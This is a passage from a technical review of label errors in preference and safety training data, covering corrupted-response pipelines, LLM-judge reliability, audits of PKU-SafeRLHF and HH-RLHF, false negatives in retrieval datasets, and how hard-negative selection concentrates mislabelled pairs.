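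An earlier version of the same study had the opposite problem. Its supposedly clean baseline contained a corrupted passage, because the formula for the number of passages to corrupt could never return zero. Some answers in that baseline placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Fasolino withdrew the baseline and a ranking of the three rules, because the rules had produced different amounts of corruption for the same request.

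An unchanged text is the least troublesome kind of failure for preference data. A program can find it by comparing the two strings. If the pair stays in the dataset anyway, the model learns nothing from it, because the chosen and rejected responses are identical and their gradients in the DPO update cancel exactly. Failures where the text did change are harder to deal with.

### Changes that miss the requested flaw

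A language model asked for a flawed response can write one without the flaw. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) gives a rare figure for this. It describes an LLM judge trained partly on synthetic preference pairs of evaluations, each made up of a critique and a verdict. The chosen evaluation had the correct verdict and the rejected one had a wrong verdict, and a generator wrote a critique arguing for each. The critique didn't match the verdict in 23.7% of the rejected evaluations, compared with 0.8% of the chosen ones.

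For example, if response A is better and the generator is told to argue for B, it might write a critique that praises A, and the pipeline then attaches the verdict "B" to it. The large gap between the two rates fits the suspicion that models are better at writing sound text than at writing flawed text on request.

The preference labels in that dataset could still be correct despite the mismatch, because the pipeline had set an incorrect verdict in advance, so the evaluation was wrong whatever the critique argued. But a mismatched rejected evaluation can contain a good critique, and preference training lowers the probability of that critique along with the verdict. The team describes using an automatic consistency check to remove mismatched evaluations from the chosen side, where they were rare.

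In safety data, if the generator fails to produce the intended flaw, usually nothing else makes the rejected response worse than the chosen one. For example, a generator told to write dangerous advice about ibuprofen may write sound advice instead.

### Checking corrupted answers by hand

Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose "Crucial Omission" corruption appeared earlier, checked by hand whether their corruptions had worked. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and to 250 creative-writing prompts. Gemini 3 Flash then corrupted each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible:

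- *Causality inversion* swaps a cause and its effect. An answer explaining that high inflation forced a central bank to raise interest rates now claims that the higher rates forced inflation up.
- *Crucial omission* deletes an essential detail.
- *Entity swap* replaces a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one.
- *Logic operator reversal* inverts a condition, a comparison or the order of events, so that an instruction to install a program only as an administrator becomes an instruction to install it only as an ordinary user.

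Gemini also wrote an "edit log" for each corruption, explaining what it had changed and why the result was an error.

Two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, reviewed 96 of the corrupted answers and judged whether each was wrong. Their guidelines defined an answer as wrong if a user who saw only that answer would get incorrect information or be led to a wrong outcome.

| Annotators' decision | Hard prompts (64) | Creative writing (32) |
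|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as intended | 59 (92.2%) | 19 (59.4%) |
| Borderline | 2 (3.1%) | 0 |
| Still acceptable | 1 (1.6%) | 13 (40.6%) |
| Too unfamiliar to decide | 2 (3.1%) | 0 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 83% to 97% | 42% to 74% |

The last row gives Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range where the true rate plausibly lies, given the sample size. The two ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the categories is unlikely to be due to chance. But the range for creative writing is so wide that the corruption might fail anywhere from a quarter of the time to more than half the time.

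If a developer had used both categories in the benchmark's two-to-one ratio, about 15% of the corrupted answers would have been acceptable. The researchers found this only by checking, and they then left creative writing out of their main results.

Creative writing is hard to corrupt because much of it can't be wrong. Moving a character from Leeds to Bradford does no damage unless the plot depends on Leeds, so the guidelines counted an edit as an error if it broke something the rest of the story relied on. Safety advice has elements of both code and creative writing, so neither success rate applies to it directly. A dose can be as definitely wrong as a line of code, but the tone of a reply to someone in distress is closer to creative writing.

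#### What the annotators could and couldn't see

The check was not blind. Annotators saw the original response, which they were told was correct, next to the corrupted version and the edit log. On topics they didn't know well, they could accept the log's explanation if it seemed convincing. Gemini wrote that explanation, so in such cases the annotators were partly relying on a description of the intended corruption to confirm that it had worked. The 92.2% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

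Annotators also judged the corrupted answer alone, not whether it was worse than the original. The researchers assumed that o3's original answers were valid, which is reasonable for a strong model but will sometimes be false. Suppose an original ibuprofen answer includes the bleeding warning but also advises taking up to twelve tablets a day, and the generator deletes both. An annotator could fairly call the new answer wrong because it lacks an essential warning, and count the corruption as a success. But the original advised an overdose, so the label could well be a flip.

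A corrupted answer can also be "still acceptable" but slightly worse than the original. In some of the 13 creative writing failures, most readers may prefer the original. The label would then be right for general quality, even though the corruption had not made the answer wrong.

### What an LLM judge catches and misses

The researchers also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each original with its corrupted version. It preferred the original in 96.6% of pairs for causality inversion, 98.7% for crucial omission, 99.2% for logic reversal and 99.4% for entity swap. These figures are higher than the annotators' success rates, partly because the judge only had to pick the better answer for the user, and a small flaw is enough to decide that. The judge may also apply the same standard for errors as the corrupter, since both come from the same family of models.

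The judge did far worse when it compared two revisions of the same corrupted answers. The researchers asked a model to revise each corrupted answer twice, once with a simulated user comment explaining the planted error and once without. They then picked out the cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, so a judge should prefer that revision.

When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected version in only 54.6% of 205 cases. It preferred the version that still contained the error in 39.0% and declared a tie in the rest. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the corrected version in 80.9% of 574 cases.

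An automatic evaluator decided which revisions fixed the error, so its mistakes affect these results too. Those mistakes are probably few, because on a sample of the corrupted answers its decisions agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the researchers repeated the experiment with complaints from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected response in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. That result deserves less weight because the evaluator's kappa with human decisions there was only 0.24.

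The judge was nearly perfect at spotting a corrupted answer but did little better than chance at recognising a repaired one, probably because the second comparison involves more differences. An original and its corrupted copy differ almost only in the flaw, while two separate revisions differ in many other ways. The revisions made without a comment also contained a larger share of stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

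The selection also made the 205 cases difficult, since they contain the errors Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix unaided. The researchers tested this explanation by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions. It chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. So a model is worse at judging flaws it would have overlooked itself.

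A judge's success on minimal edits is therefore poor evidence of its success on other preference pairs. Responses from opposed prompts or from two different models differ in length, tone and structure as well as in safety, and any of these differences can affect which response the judge prefers.

### Unsafe, but not in the intended way

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had people review a whole dataset, *ATBench*. This benchmark contains 1,000 *trajectories*, which are complete records of an AI agent carrying out a task over several steps with tools such as web search or email. It isn't preference data, but it was built in a similar way. A planning model received a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and the kind of harm that should result. The pipeline then generated safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario and took their labels from the plan. Automatic rules and a language model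 removed trajectories that were malformed, implausible or inconsistent with their labels.

Five of the researchers then reviewed all 1,000 trajectories. Two of them independently checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. They changed five labels, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The corrected benchmark has 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories, so there were 500 of each before the review. In four of the 500 trajectories that were supposed to show a failure, or 0.8%, the agent had done nothing unsafe.

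This error rate is much lower than in the creative-writing sample, but the two rates measure different things. The reviewers saw only examples that had passed the automatic filters, so their corrections show how many bad labels remained after filtering, not how often the generator failed.

The more detailed labels needed far more correction. Of the 497 unsafe trajectories, 129 (26%) had at least one wrong label for the source of risk, type of failure or resulting harm. The reviewers made 165 corrections: 64 to the source, 67 to the failure and 34 to the harm. The agent had done something unsafe in these trajectories, but the labels misdescribed what it was or how it came about.

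If a generator adds a different safety flaw from the one it was told to add, a plain preference label is still correct, because a response with an unplanned safety flaw is less safe than one without. The mistake matters when a developer wants to teach something specific. Suppose a generator is told to delete the bleeding warning from the ibuprofen answer, but keeps the warning and raises the dose. The rejected answer is less safe, so the label is correct, but a dataset meant to teach the model about warnings now contains an example about doses. If most of the dataset had this problem, the noise rate for safety would be zero and the model would still not learn what the developer intended.

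Some of the detailed corrections were also needed because the categories are vague. Three further annotators independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. On average, they matched the reviewed labels 84.7% of the time for both the source of risk and the harm, but only 67.3% of the time for the type of failure.

This independent exercise covered only the detailed labels. For the safe-or-unsafe label, the reviewers could see the existing label and changed it when the trajectory didn't support it. People who review labels this way tend to leave doubtful cases unchanged. Language models that classified the trajectories without seeing the labels disagreed with them far more often. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 76.4% of the labels. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is difficult, and they are probably mostly right, because risks that unfold over many steps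 are easy to miss. But to confirm that only about one label in 200 was wrong, a second group of people would have to label the trajectories without seeing the existing labels.

### Human labels and the criterion behind them

The audit by Kumar and colleagues seems to show more errors in datasets where people compared the responses themselves, although one might expect fewer. As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. If read as noise rates, these figures would be much higher than any found in the corrupted data.

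They aren't noise rates, because each describes only one side of the pair. A flip on safety requires an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected response in the same pair. The audit doesn't report that number, but it can be worked out from the number of pairs that were kept. The team kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Let $U$ be the share of pairs with an unsafe chosen response, $S$ the share with a safe rejected response, $K$ the share kept, and $I$ the share in which both faults occur together, which are the inverted pairs. Every discarded pair has at least one of the faults. Adding $U$ and $S$ counts the inverted pairs twice, so

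$$1 - K = U + S - I, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad I = U + S + K - 1.$$

That gives 82.2 + 2.1 + 16.0 − 100 = 0.3% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.6 + 87.2 + 8.0 − 100 = 1.8% for HH-RLHF. The other combinations follow by subtraction.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
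| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The calculation assumes that the published shares refer to all the raw pairs and that the team applied no other filter. If they had also removed duplicates, for example, $K$ would be too low and the real share of inverted pairs would be higher. Even then, the share couldn't exceed 2.1% in PKU-SafeRLHF, because at most 2.1% of pairs had a safe rejected response, or 6.6% in HH-RLHF, because at most 6.6% had an unsafe chosen response. Rounding in the published figures could move either estimate by about 0.1 percentage points.

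Relatively few labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF are backwards on safety. Where GPT-4o-mini judged one response safe and the other unsafe, human annotators preferred the safe one in about 98% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 81% in HH-RLHF. Almost all the other pairs contain two unsafe responses or two safe ones.

The example Kumar and colleagues use to illustrate the problem in PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore unrepresentative. A user asks how to conceal a licence plate to take petrol without paying. The chosen response offers a muddled suggestion about hiding the plate, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would actually help. Kumar and colleagues describe the chosen response as assisting with the crime and the rejected one as not doing so. On that reading, the pair is a true inversion and belongs to the 0.3%.

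Their example from HH-RLHF is closer to the usual case. A user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Training on this pair would favour a willing tone over a refusal, which is a fair objection to using it for safety. But neither response gives away the address, so judged by content, the pair is a false contrast rather than a flip.

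Two responses with the same safety label can still differ in safety. A vague remark about picking locks and a set of working instructions might both be labeled unsafe, but an annotator would be right to mark the vague one as safer. A judge that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" can't capture this difference. The 81.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore an upper limit on false contrasts among the pairs with two unsafe responses, and the real number could be much smaller.

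#### One judge's verdicts

GPT-4o-mini made every classification behind these figures, and Kumar and colleagues tested it on other material. They drew 200 model-written responses to prompts from safety benchmarks. The judge had classified 100 of these responses as safe and 100 as unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the responses without seeing its classifications, and the judge agreed with them on 93.0%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses that it had classified as safe. Three other judges agreed with the researchers on 82.0% to 91.0% of the responses, so a different judge would have produced different figures in the table.

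Errors of that size matter most for inversions, the rarest combination. In pairs where both responses are unsafe, the judge would need to mislabel only about one in 250 rejected responses as safe to produce as many apparent inversions in PKU-SafeRLHF as the calculation finds, so the 0.3% may consist largely of judge errors.

Older results depend heavily on who classifies the responses and on which version of the data is used. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, describe a release of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 330,000 pairs. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 37.24% of pairs, both were safe in 15.68%, and both were unsafe in 47.08%, apparently according to the dataset's own safety labels. They also ran automatic classifiers on the preferred responses. The Beaver classifier, from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, flagged 8.03% of them in that dataset and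 33.88% in HH-RLHF. Perspective, which mainly detects openly abusive language, flagged 1.58% and 4.04% respectively.

GPT-4o-mini's corresponding figures are 82.2% and 6.6%. It rated the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF far more dangerous than those in HH-RLHF, while both older classifiers rated them less dangerous. The samples differ, so the real disagreement may be somewhat smaller than this suggests. Even so, a claim that most chosen responses in a dataset are unsafe should name the judge and the dataset release. Duan and colleagues' own results are also inconsistent. If both responses are unsafe in 47.08% of pairs, at least that share of preferred responses must be unsafe, but the Beaver classifier flagged about a sixth as many.

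The high share of pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe depends less on the judge. It was 63% in the release that Duan and colleagues describe. They also cite the safety data that Meta used to train Llama 2 in 2023, in which both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both unsafe in 35%.

These findings don't show that the annotators did poor work. As far as the audit can tell, those who labelled PKU-SafeRLHF nearly always marked the safer response, but they did not certify that it was safe. If the labels in HH-RLHF reflect helpfulness, as Kumar and colleagues describe, they are not evidence that the preferred response is either more or less safe. A human label records only the annotator's answer to the question they were asked. Someone asked which ibuprofen answer is more helpful for a headache might reasonably pick the short one without the warning, and that label would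 be correct for helpfulness but wrong if a developer put the pair into a safety dataset.

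## Why do harder negatives carry more wrong labels?

Developers who want hard negatives often generate many corrupted responses and keep those that a model can barely distinguish from the originals. This also selects corruptions that failed to make the response worse. If the generator deletes one copy of a repeated warning from the ibuprofen answer, a reward model gives the two versions nearly equal scores because they are about equally safe. It may also give nearly equal scores to an answer and a copy that has lost its only warning, if it hasn't yet learned that the warning matters. The developer wants only the second pair, but the scores don't distinguish it from the first.

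Flips look harder still. A good reward model prefers the "rejected" answer, so the pair looks like one that the model gets badly wrong.

### How a filter concentrates failures

Suppose a generator corrupts 10,000 answers and 8% of the corruptions fail, close to the rate that Don-Yehiya's annotators found on technical prompts. This gives 9,200 sound pairs and 800 failures, counting false contrasts and flips together. A filter then keeps only the pairs that are hard for a reward model. Assume that these make up 20% of the sound pairs and 70% of the failures, which leaves 1,840 sound pairs and 560 failures. The noise rate rises from 8% to 23% because the filter removes 80% of the sound pairs but only 30% of the failures.

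The two keep rates are assumptions, not measurements, and the result depends heavily on them. If a share $f$ of the corruptions fail, and the filter keeps a share $k_f$ of the failures and $k_s$ of the sound pairs, then

$$\text{noise rate after filtering} = \frac{f\,k_f}{f\,k_f + (1-f)\,k_s}.$$

| Failures before filtering | Sound pairs kept | Failures kept | Noise rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
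| 8% | 20% | 70% | 23% |
| 8% | 5% | 70% | 55% |
| 8% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

The 55% could come from using a better reward model. A better model detects more of the real flaws, so fewer sound pairs count as hard, while the failures remain as hard as before. With a perfect reward model, only the failures would count as hard. Crome's filter has this weakness because it discards pairs whose label a baseline reward model already supports with confidence.

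The noise rate stays at 8% when the filter keeps sound and failed pairs equally often. That could happen if the developer measured difficulty by shared wording, because deleting one sentence leaves the same amount of text in common whether or not the sentence mattered. The noise rate rises most when the measure of difficulty depends on a model's judgement of quality, because that judgement separates sound pairs from failed ones.

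If a developer checks a random sample of corruptions before filtering for difficulty and finds that 8% failed, that figure will underestimate the label noise in the pairs that remain after filtering.

### Evidence from document retrieval

Researchers have measured this problem best in document retrieval, where a model called a retriever finds passages relevant to a query. Developers train it on queries, each paired with at least one passage known to be relevant and a set of hard negatives, which are passages that a search system ranks highly for the query but that nobody has marked as relevant. For MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, human assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones. Training treats the rest as irrelevant, so a "negative" is often just a passage nobody has read. Choi, Kim and colleagues point out in *ARHN* (2026) that the usual search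 for hard negatives selects for difficulty without checking whether a passage contains the answer.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to check the hard negatives in six training datasets. GPT-4o-mini examined every query with its passages, and the larger GPT-4o rechecked those GPT-4o-mini flagged. The table shows the share of queries with at least one false negative, meaning a relevant passage marked as irrelevant.

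| Dataset | Queries | Hard negatives per query | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 25 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 15 | 66% | 33% |
| NQ | 58,568 | 98 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 20 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 20 | 13% | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 20 | 16% | 3% |

These shares are calculated from the counts in the paper. For MS MARCO, the counts give 67%, although the paper's text reports 56%. Neither figure is comparable with a noise rate for preference pairs, because both are shares of queries and each query has many negatives. Across the datasets, 58% of the affected queries had one false negative and 19% had two. This suggests that roughly 4% to 7% of the individual negatives in MS MARCO were false.

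The examples include both kinds of label error. For a query about the meaning of yin and yang, the positive and the negatives all explain the term correctly, which makes them false contrasts. There is a flip in the example about when the premier professional ice hockey league was established. The passage marked as relevant gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded, while a "negative" gives the correct year, 1917.

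#### Do the hardest negatives contain the errors?

One experiment by Thakur and colleagues comes close to measuring the selection effect directly. For each query where GPT-4o had found false negatives, they sorted the hard negatives with a *reranker*, a model that reads a query and a passage together and scores their relevance. They then took the same number of passages from the top of the ranking as there were false negatives. With one of the strongest rerankers, 49% of these top passages were false negatives for FiQA-2018, 64% for HotpotQA, 78% for FEVER and 88% for SciDocsRR. By comparison, if a HotpotQA query has one false negative among 20 passages, a random pick would find it 5% of the time.

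A developer who used those scores to choose the hardest negatives for these queries would have collected mostly mislabelled passages, except in FiQA-2018, where about half would have been mislabelled. The result does not apply to queries without false negatives, where the top passage is a real hard negative.

It also relies on GPT-4o's judgement of which negatives were false. Three people labelled 670 of the passages without seeing the model's decisions, and GPT-4o agreed with them only modestly (Cohen's kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini). Some of its corrections were clearly wrong. For a query asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* as relevant. The true shares of false negatives could therefore differ considerably from those in the table.

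#### What correcting the labels achieved

The team then trained retrievers on different versions of the data and tested each retriever on 16 datasets from the BEIR benchmark. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which rates the top ten search results from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of false negatives | Small retriever (E5) | Large retriever (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 0.508 | 0.504 |
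| Discarded | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabelled as relevant | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling helped more on the seven test datasets unrelated to the training data, where the small retriever improved from 0.425 to 0.445. On AIR-Bench, a separate benchmark covering specialised fields such as law and finance, it improved from 0.368 to 0.386.

Discarding the false negatives made almost no difference, and with the large retriever it slightly lowered the score. Relabelling also removes the wrong labels, but it gives the model extra correct examples of relevant passages, which may account for much of the improvement. The experiments are therefore good evidence that hard negatives contain many errors, but weaker evidence that those errors hurt performance much.

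Choi and colleagues corrected the same datasets with Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The model copies a snippet that answers the query from each passage, or marks the passage as having none, and then ranks the snippets. A negative becomes a positive if its snippet ranks above the original positive's. If its snippet ranks lower, the researchers remove it from the dataset, and if it has no snippet, it remains a negative. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, an average of 1.6 out of ten negatives per query became positives and 2.2 were removed. The small retriever's score rose from 0.508 to 0.521.

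The smallest labelling model, Qwen3-8B, changed seven of the ten negatives, and the score fell to 0.501. A weak labeller can evidently add more errors than it removes.

The 0.521 needs confirmation. The paper's scores for relabelling alone match, to three decimal places on all 16 test datasets, the scores that Thakur's team had already published for a different procedure, which discarded the false negatives flagged by GPT-4o-mini. Six of the 16 scores behind the 0.521 also match the team's results for relabelling with GPT-4o-mini. The match on all 16 datasets looks like a copying error, and because of it, readers can't tell how much each step of the newer method contributed.

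Results from retrieval show that the selection effect is real, but the error rates found there don't carry over to corrupted safety responses. Nobody deliberately makes a retrieved passage worse. It either happens to be irrelevant or is counted as irrelevant because the labelling is incomplete. With a corrupted safety response, the generator has at least been told to introduce a specific flaw, such as removing a warning.

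### Where harder negatives helped language models

If hard negatives carry more wrong labels, one might expect them to make models worse. Some experiments with language models show the opposite.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, carried the idea of hard negatives over from retrieval. They trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using repeated rounds of DPO. The chosen response was always a correct solution. They compared four kinds of rejected response, from easiest to hardest:

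- a response to an unrelated problem
- a response to a related problem
- an incorrect solution sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random
- an incorrect solution sampled at a lower temperature.

At a lower temperature, a model samples mostly high-probability text, so its errors are ones it is likely to make. Each increase in the negatives' difficulty produced a better model.

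The team describes both of the harder kinds as incorrect solutions, and the problems have reference answers to compare them with. A correct solution that looked like a near miss would not have qualified as a negative. The labels stayed correct as the difficulty increased, so the selection effect could not occur. This is good evidence for hard negatives with known faults, but it provides little evidence about those whose faults nobody has confirmed.

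The same researchers also varied the temperature in an experiment on general instructions, which have no reference answers. Lowering the temperature improved the trained model up to a point, then made it worse. They attribute the decline to less varied responses. Wrong labels could also have contributed, because a reward model will make more mistakes when it ranks very similar responses. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

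#### Giving hard responses more weight

Hard Preference Sampling, the method of Zou and colleagues behind *HPS*, deliberately concentrates training on rejected responses that score almost as well as the chosen one. Each prompt has one preferred response and a set of dispreferred ones. During training, the method draws a dispreferred response $y$ with probability

$$q(x,y) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, r(x,y)}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma\, r(x,y_i)}},$$

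where $r$ is the score from an existing reward model, the sum runs over all the dispreferred responses, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the score matters. Suppose three dispreferred responses score 1, 0 and −1. With $\gamma = 5$, the method picks the one that scores 1 more than 99% of the time. With $\gamma = -5$, it picks the one that scores −1 just as often. The team raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 over the course of training, so the model started with easy negatives and finished with hard ones.

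The paper's experiments generated 100 responses per prompt, so the runner-up is often likely to be about as good as the winner. If a model writes two sound refusals of a dangerous request, the one that scores slightly higher becomes the preferred response and the other becomes the hardest negative. Late in training, the method selects that negative almost every time, which makes the selection effect strongest at that stage. The paper describes an extension for cases where several responses are valid.

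The method's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. In the limit of very large $\gamma$ and many responses, minimising the loss maximises the gap between the preferred response and its closest competitor. This is desirable if the competitor is worse, but if the two are equally good, the model learns the largest possible gap where there should be none.

The main result is a larger margin between preferred and dispreferred responses. On HH-RLHF, the average margin, before multiplication by $\beta$, was 2.723 with the new method and 0.349 with ordinary DPO. The team interprets this as less harmful output, but a model can also widen the margin by lowering the probability of a safe response. An independent reward model scored the two trained models' outputs almost the same, at 0.430 and 0.431. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored the new method slightly lower, at 0.407 versus 0.417.

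Other evaluations were more favourable. Twenty people rated responses to 30 prompts and gave the new method an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, an LLM judge preferred the new method's response in 58.7% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 13.6%, and rated the rest as ties. These results suggest the method didn't do serious harm, even though its hardest negatives weren't checked.

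### Where difficult pairs did harm

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset randomly in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and calculated each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this for three random splits and used each pair's average loss as its difficulty.

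They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset that Crome also used. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts for which an evaluator prefers the model's response to GPT-4-Turbo's. Training on the difficult pairs lowered it by 9.4%. When they trained a Mistral model on only the easier half, its win rate, adjusted for response length, was 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO on all the pairs. For a Llama model, the rates were 24.9% and 18.2%.

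The team argues that the difficult pairs are mostly labelled correctly but are too hard for the model. Their measure of difficulty, the loss, can't establish this because it is also a good detector of wrong labels. If a model has learned from other pairs to prefer answers with a drug warning, a swapped pair contradicts what it has learned. At a margin of −3, that pair has a loss of 3.05. A false contrast with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69, as does a correctly labelled pair whose flaw the model can't detect. Sorting by loss therefore ranks clear flips as the most difficult pairs and mixes false contrasts with real hard negatives. The difficulty ranking was stable across repeated training runs, but wrong labels would also produce a stable ranking.

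#### Attempts to separate difficult from mislabelled

To test whether wrong labels were responsible, the team swapped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still declined when training reached them. This rules out that most of those pairs were flips, but not much more. If 20% of them had been flips, swapping all the labels would have corrected those and made the other 80% wrong. Swapping also cannot fix a false contrast, because the two responses are equally good in either order.

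The team ran this test only on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla, which they describe as high-quality. Difficult examples did more harm on UltraFeedback, where they acknowledge that others had found mislabelled pairs. There they tried a more selective correction, swapping only the pairs that a reward model identified as wrong. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. These gains are small, but they depend on how many of the errors the reward model found, and false contrasts would again have stayed in the data.

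The best evidence that some pairs are difficult rather than mislabelled comes from comparing models of different sizes. On the Argilla dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. If the pairs that the smaller model did better without had all been mislabelled, the larger model should have gained nothing from them. Part of the difference could still come from better sorting, because a more capable model may rank mislabelled pairs closer to the hard end, leaving more usable pairs before them. Wrong labels are therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the study doesn't show how large a part they play.

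#### Pairs with similar scores

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the distance between the two responses. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These can form 21 pairs, and the team trained four models on each, 84 in total.

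The best rejected response usually scored two standard deviations below the mean. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%. Developers usually pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which gave about three percentage points less. Those extreme pairs had the lowest training loss, and the team suspects that the model overfitted to them.

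Close pairs did much worse. When the rejected response was at $\mu + \sigma$ and the chosen one at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the win rate was only 34.63%. A reward model alone decided the order of each pair, so some of these labels must be wrong. If half the variation in scores for a prompt were measurement error, and both the errors and the true quality followed normal distributions, the lower-scoring response would be the better one in about 24% of pairs one standard deviation apart, but in only 0.2% of pairs four apart. A reward model with smaller errors would mislabel fewer pairs at both distances, but its mistakes would still fall mainly on the close pairs.

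Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the poor result. The team says the model can't learn meaningful distinctions from such similar responses, which could be true even with perfect labels. None of the 21 combinations made a model worse than it was before DPO, which suggests that the reward model still usually ordered close pairs correctly.

The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. In the practical version of their method, the researchers use the lowest-scoring of five random responses in place of the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, yet the method still worked well.

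### Do checked labels explain the disagreement?

Kumar and colleagues provide a test case in safety training because they kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts these pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three groups, which it trains on one at a time. Within each group, training starts with only the easiest pairs. The pool grows with the square root of the time elapsed, so about half the group is available after a quarter of the steps. After each group, the newly trained model replaces the reference model in the DPO loss.

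The team started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training others had removed, and tested them on three safety benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data. The results below are averages over the models and benchmarks.

| Training method, on the same cleaned pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO in random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
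| Three groups with updated reference models, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, without groups | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% |

The full method reduced harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points, and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Finishing with the hardest pairs did no apparent harm, possibly because the labels had been cleaned, whereas in Gao's experiments performance declined when training reached the hardest pairs. However, every method compared used the same cleaned pairs, so the experiment measures the benefit of the training schedule, not of the cleaning. It also didn't include a version trained without the hardest pairs.

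The two studies also mean different things by "hard". Kumar's team uses the embedding comparison described earlier, which gives each pair the score

$$\cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where the cosine measures similarity, $e_{\text{model}}$ is the embedding of the untrained model's own answer, and a low score means a hard pair. If the two responses are near copies, the terms almost cancel and the score is close to zero, so the pair doesn't land among the hardest. A flipped pair may even look easy. The untrained models answered most harmful requests, so their answers would tend to resemble the unsafe response, which a flip marks as chosen. Even without cleaning, this measure would probably collect fewer failed corruptions at the hard end than a reward gap or a held-out loss.

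| Study | Basis for treating the rejected response as worse | Effect of harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, mathematics | It was an incorrect solution | Better models |
| Cai and colleagues, programming | It failed unit tests | Slightly worse than less similar faulty programs |
| Kumar and colleagues, safety | GPT-4o-mini judged it unsafe and the chosen response safe | Better models when the hardest pairs came last |
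| Zou and colleagues, helpfulness and safety | Reward-model scores | Wider margins and slightly higher human ratings |
| Gao and colleagues, general instructions | The dataset's existing labels | Lower win rates |
| Xiao and colleagues, general instructions | Reward-model scores | Lower win rates for close pairs |

This pattern partly matches whether the labels had been checked. Harder negatives did well in mathematics, where they were known to be wrong, and badly in the two studies of general instructions, where nobody had confirmed the labels. But Cai's team had confirmed every fault and still found no advantage for the most similar programs, while Zou's team relied on reward-model scores and saw modest improvements. The studies also differ in task, model and definition of difficulty, and any of these could account for some of the disagreement.

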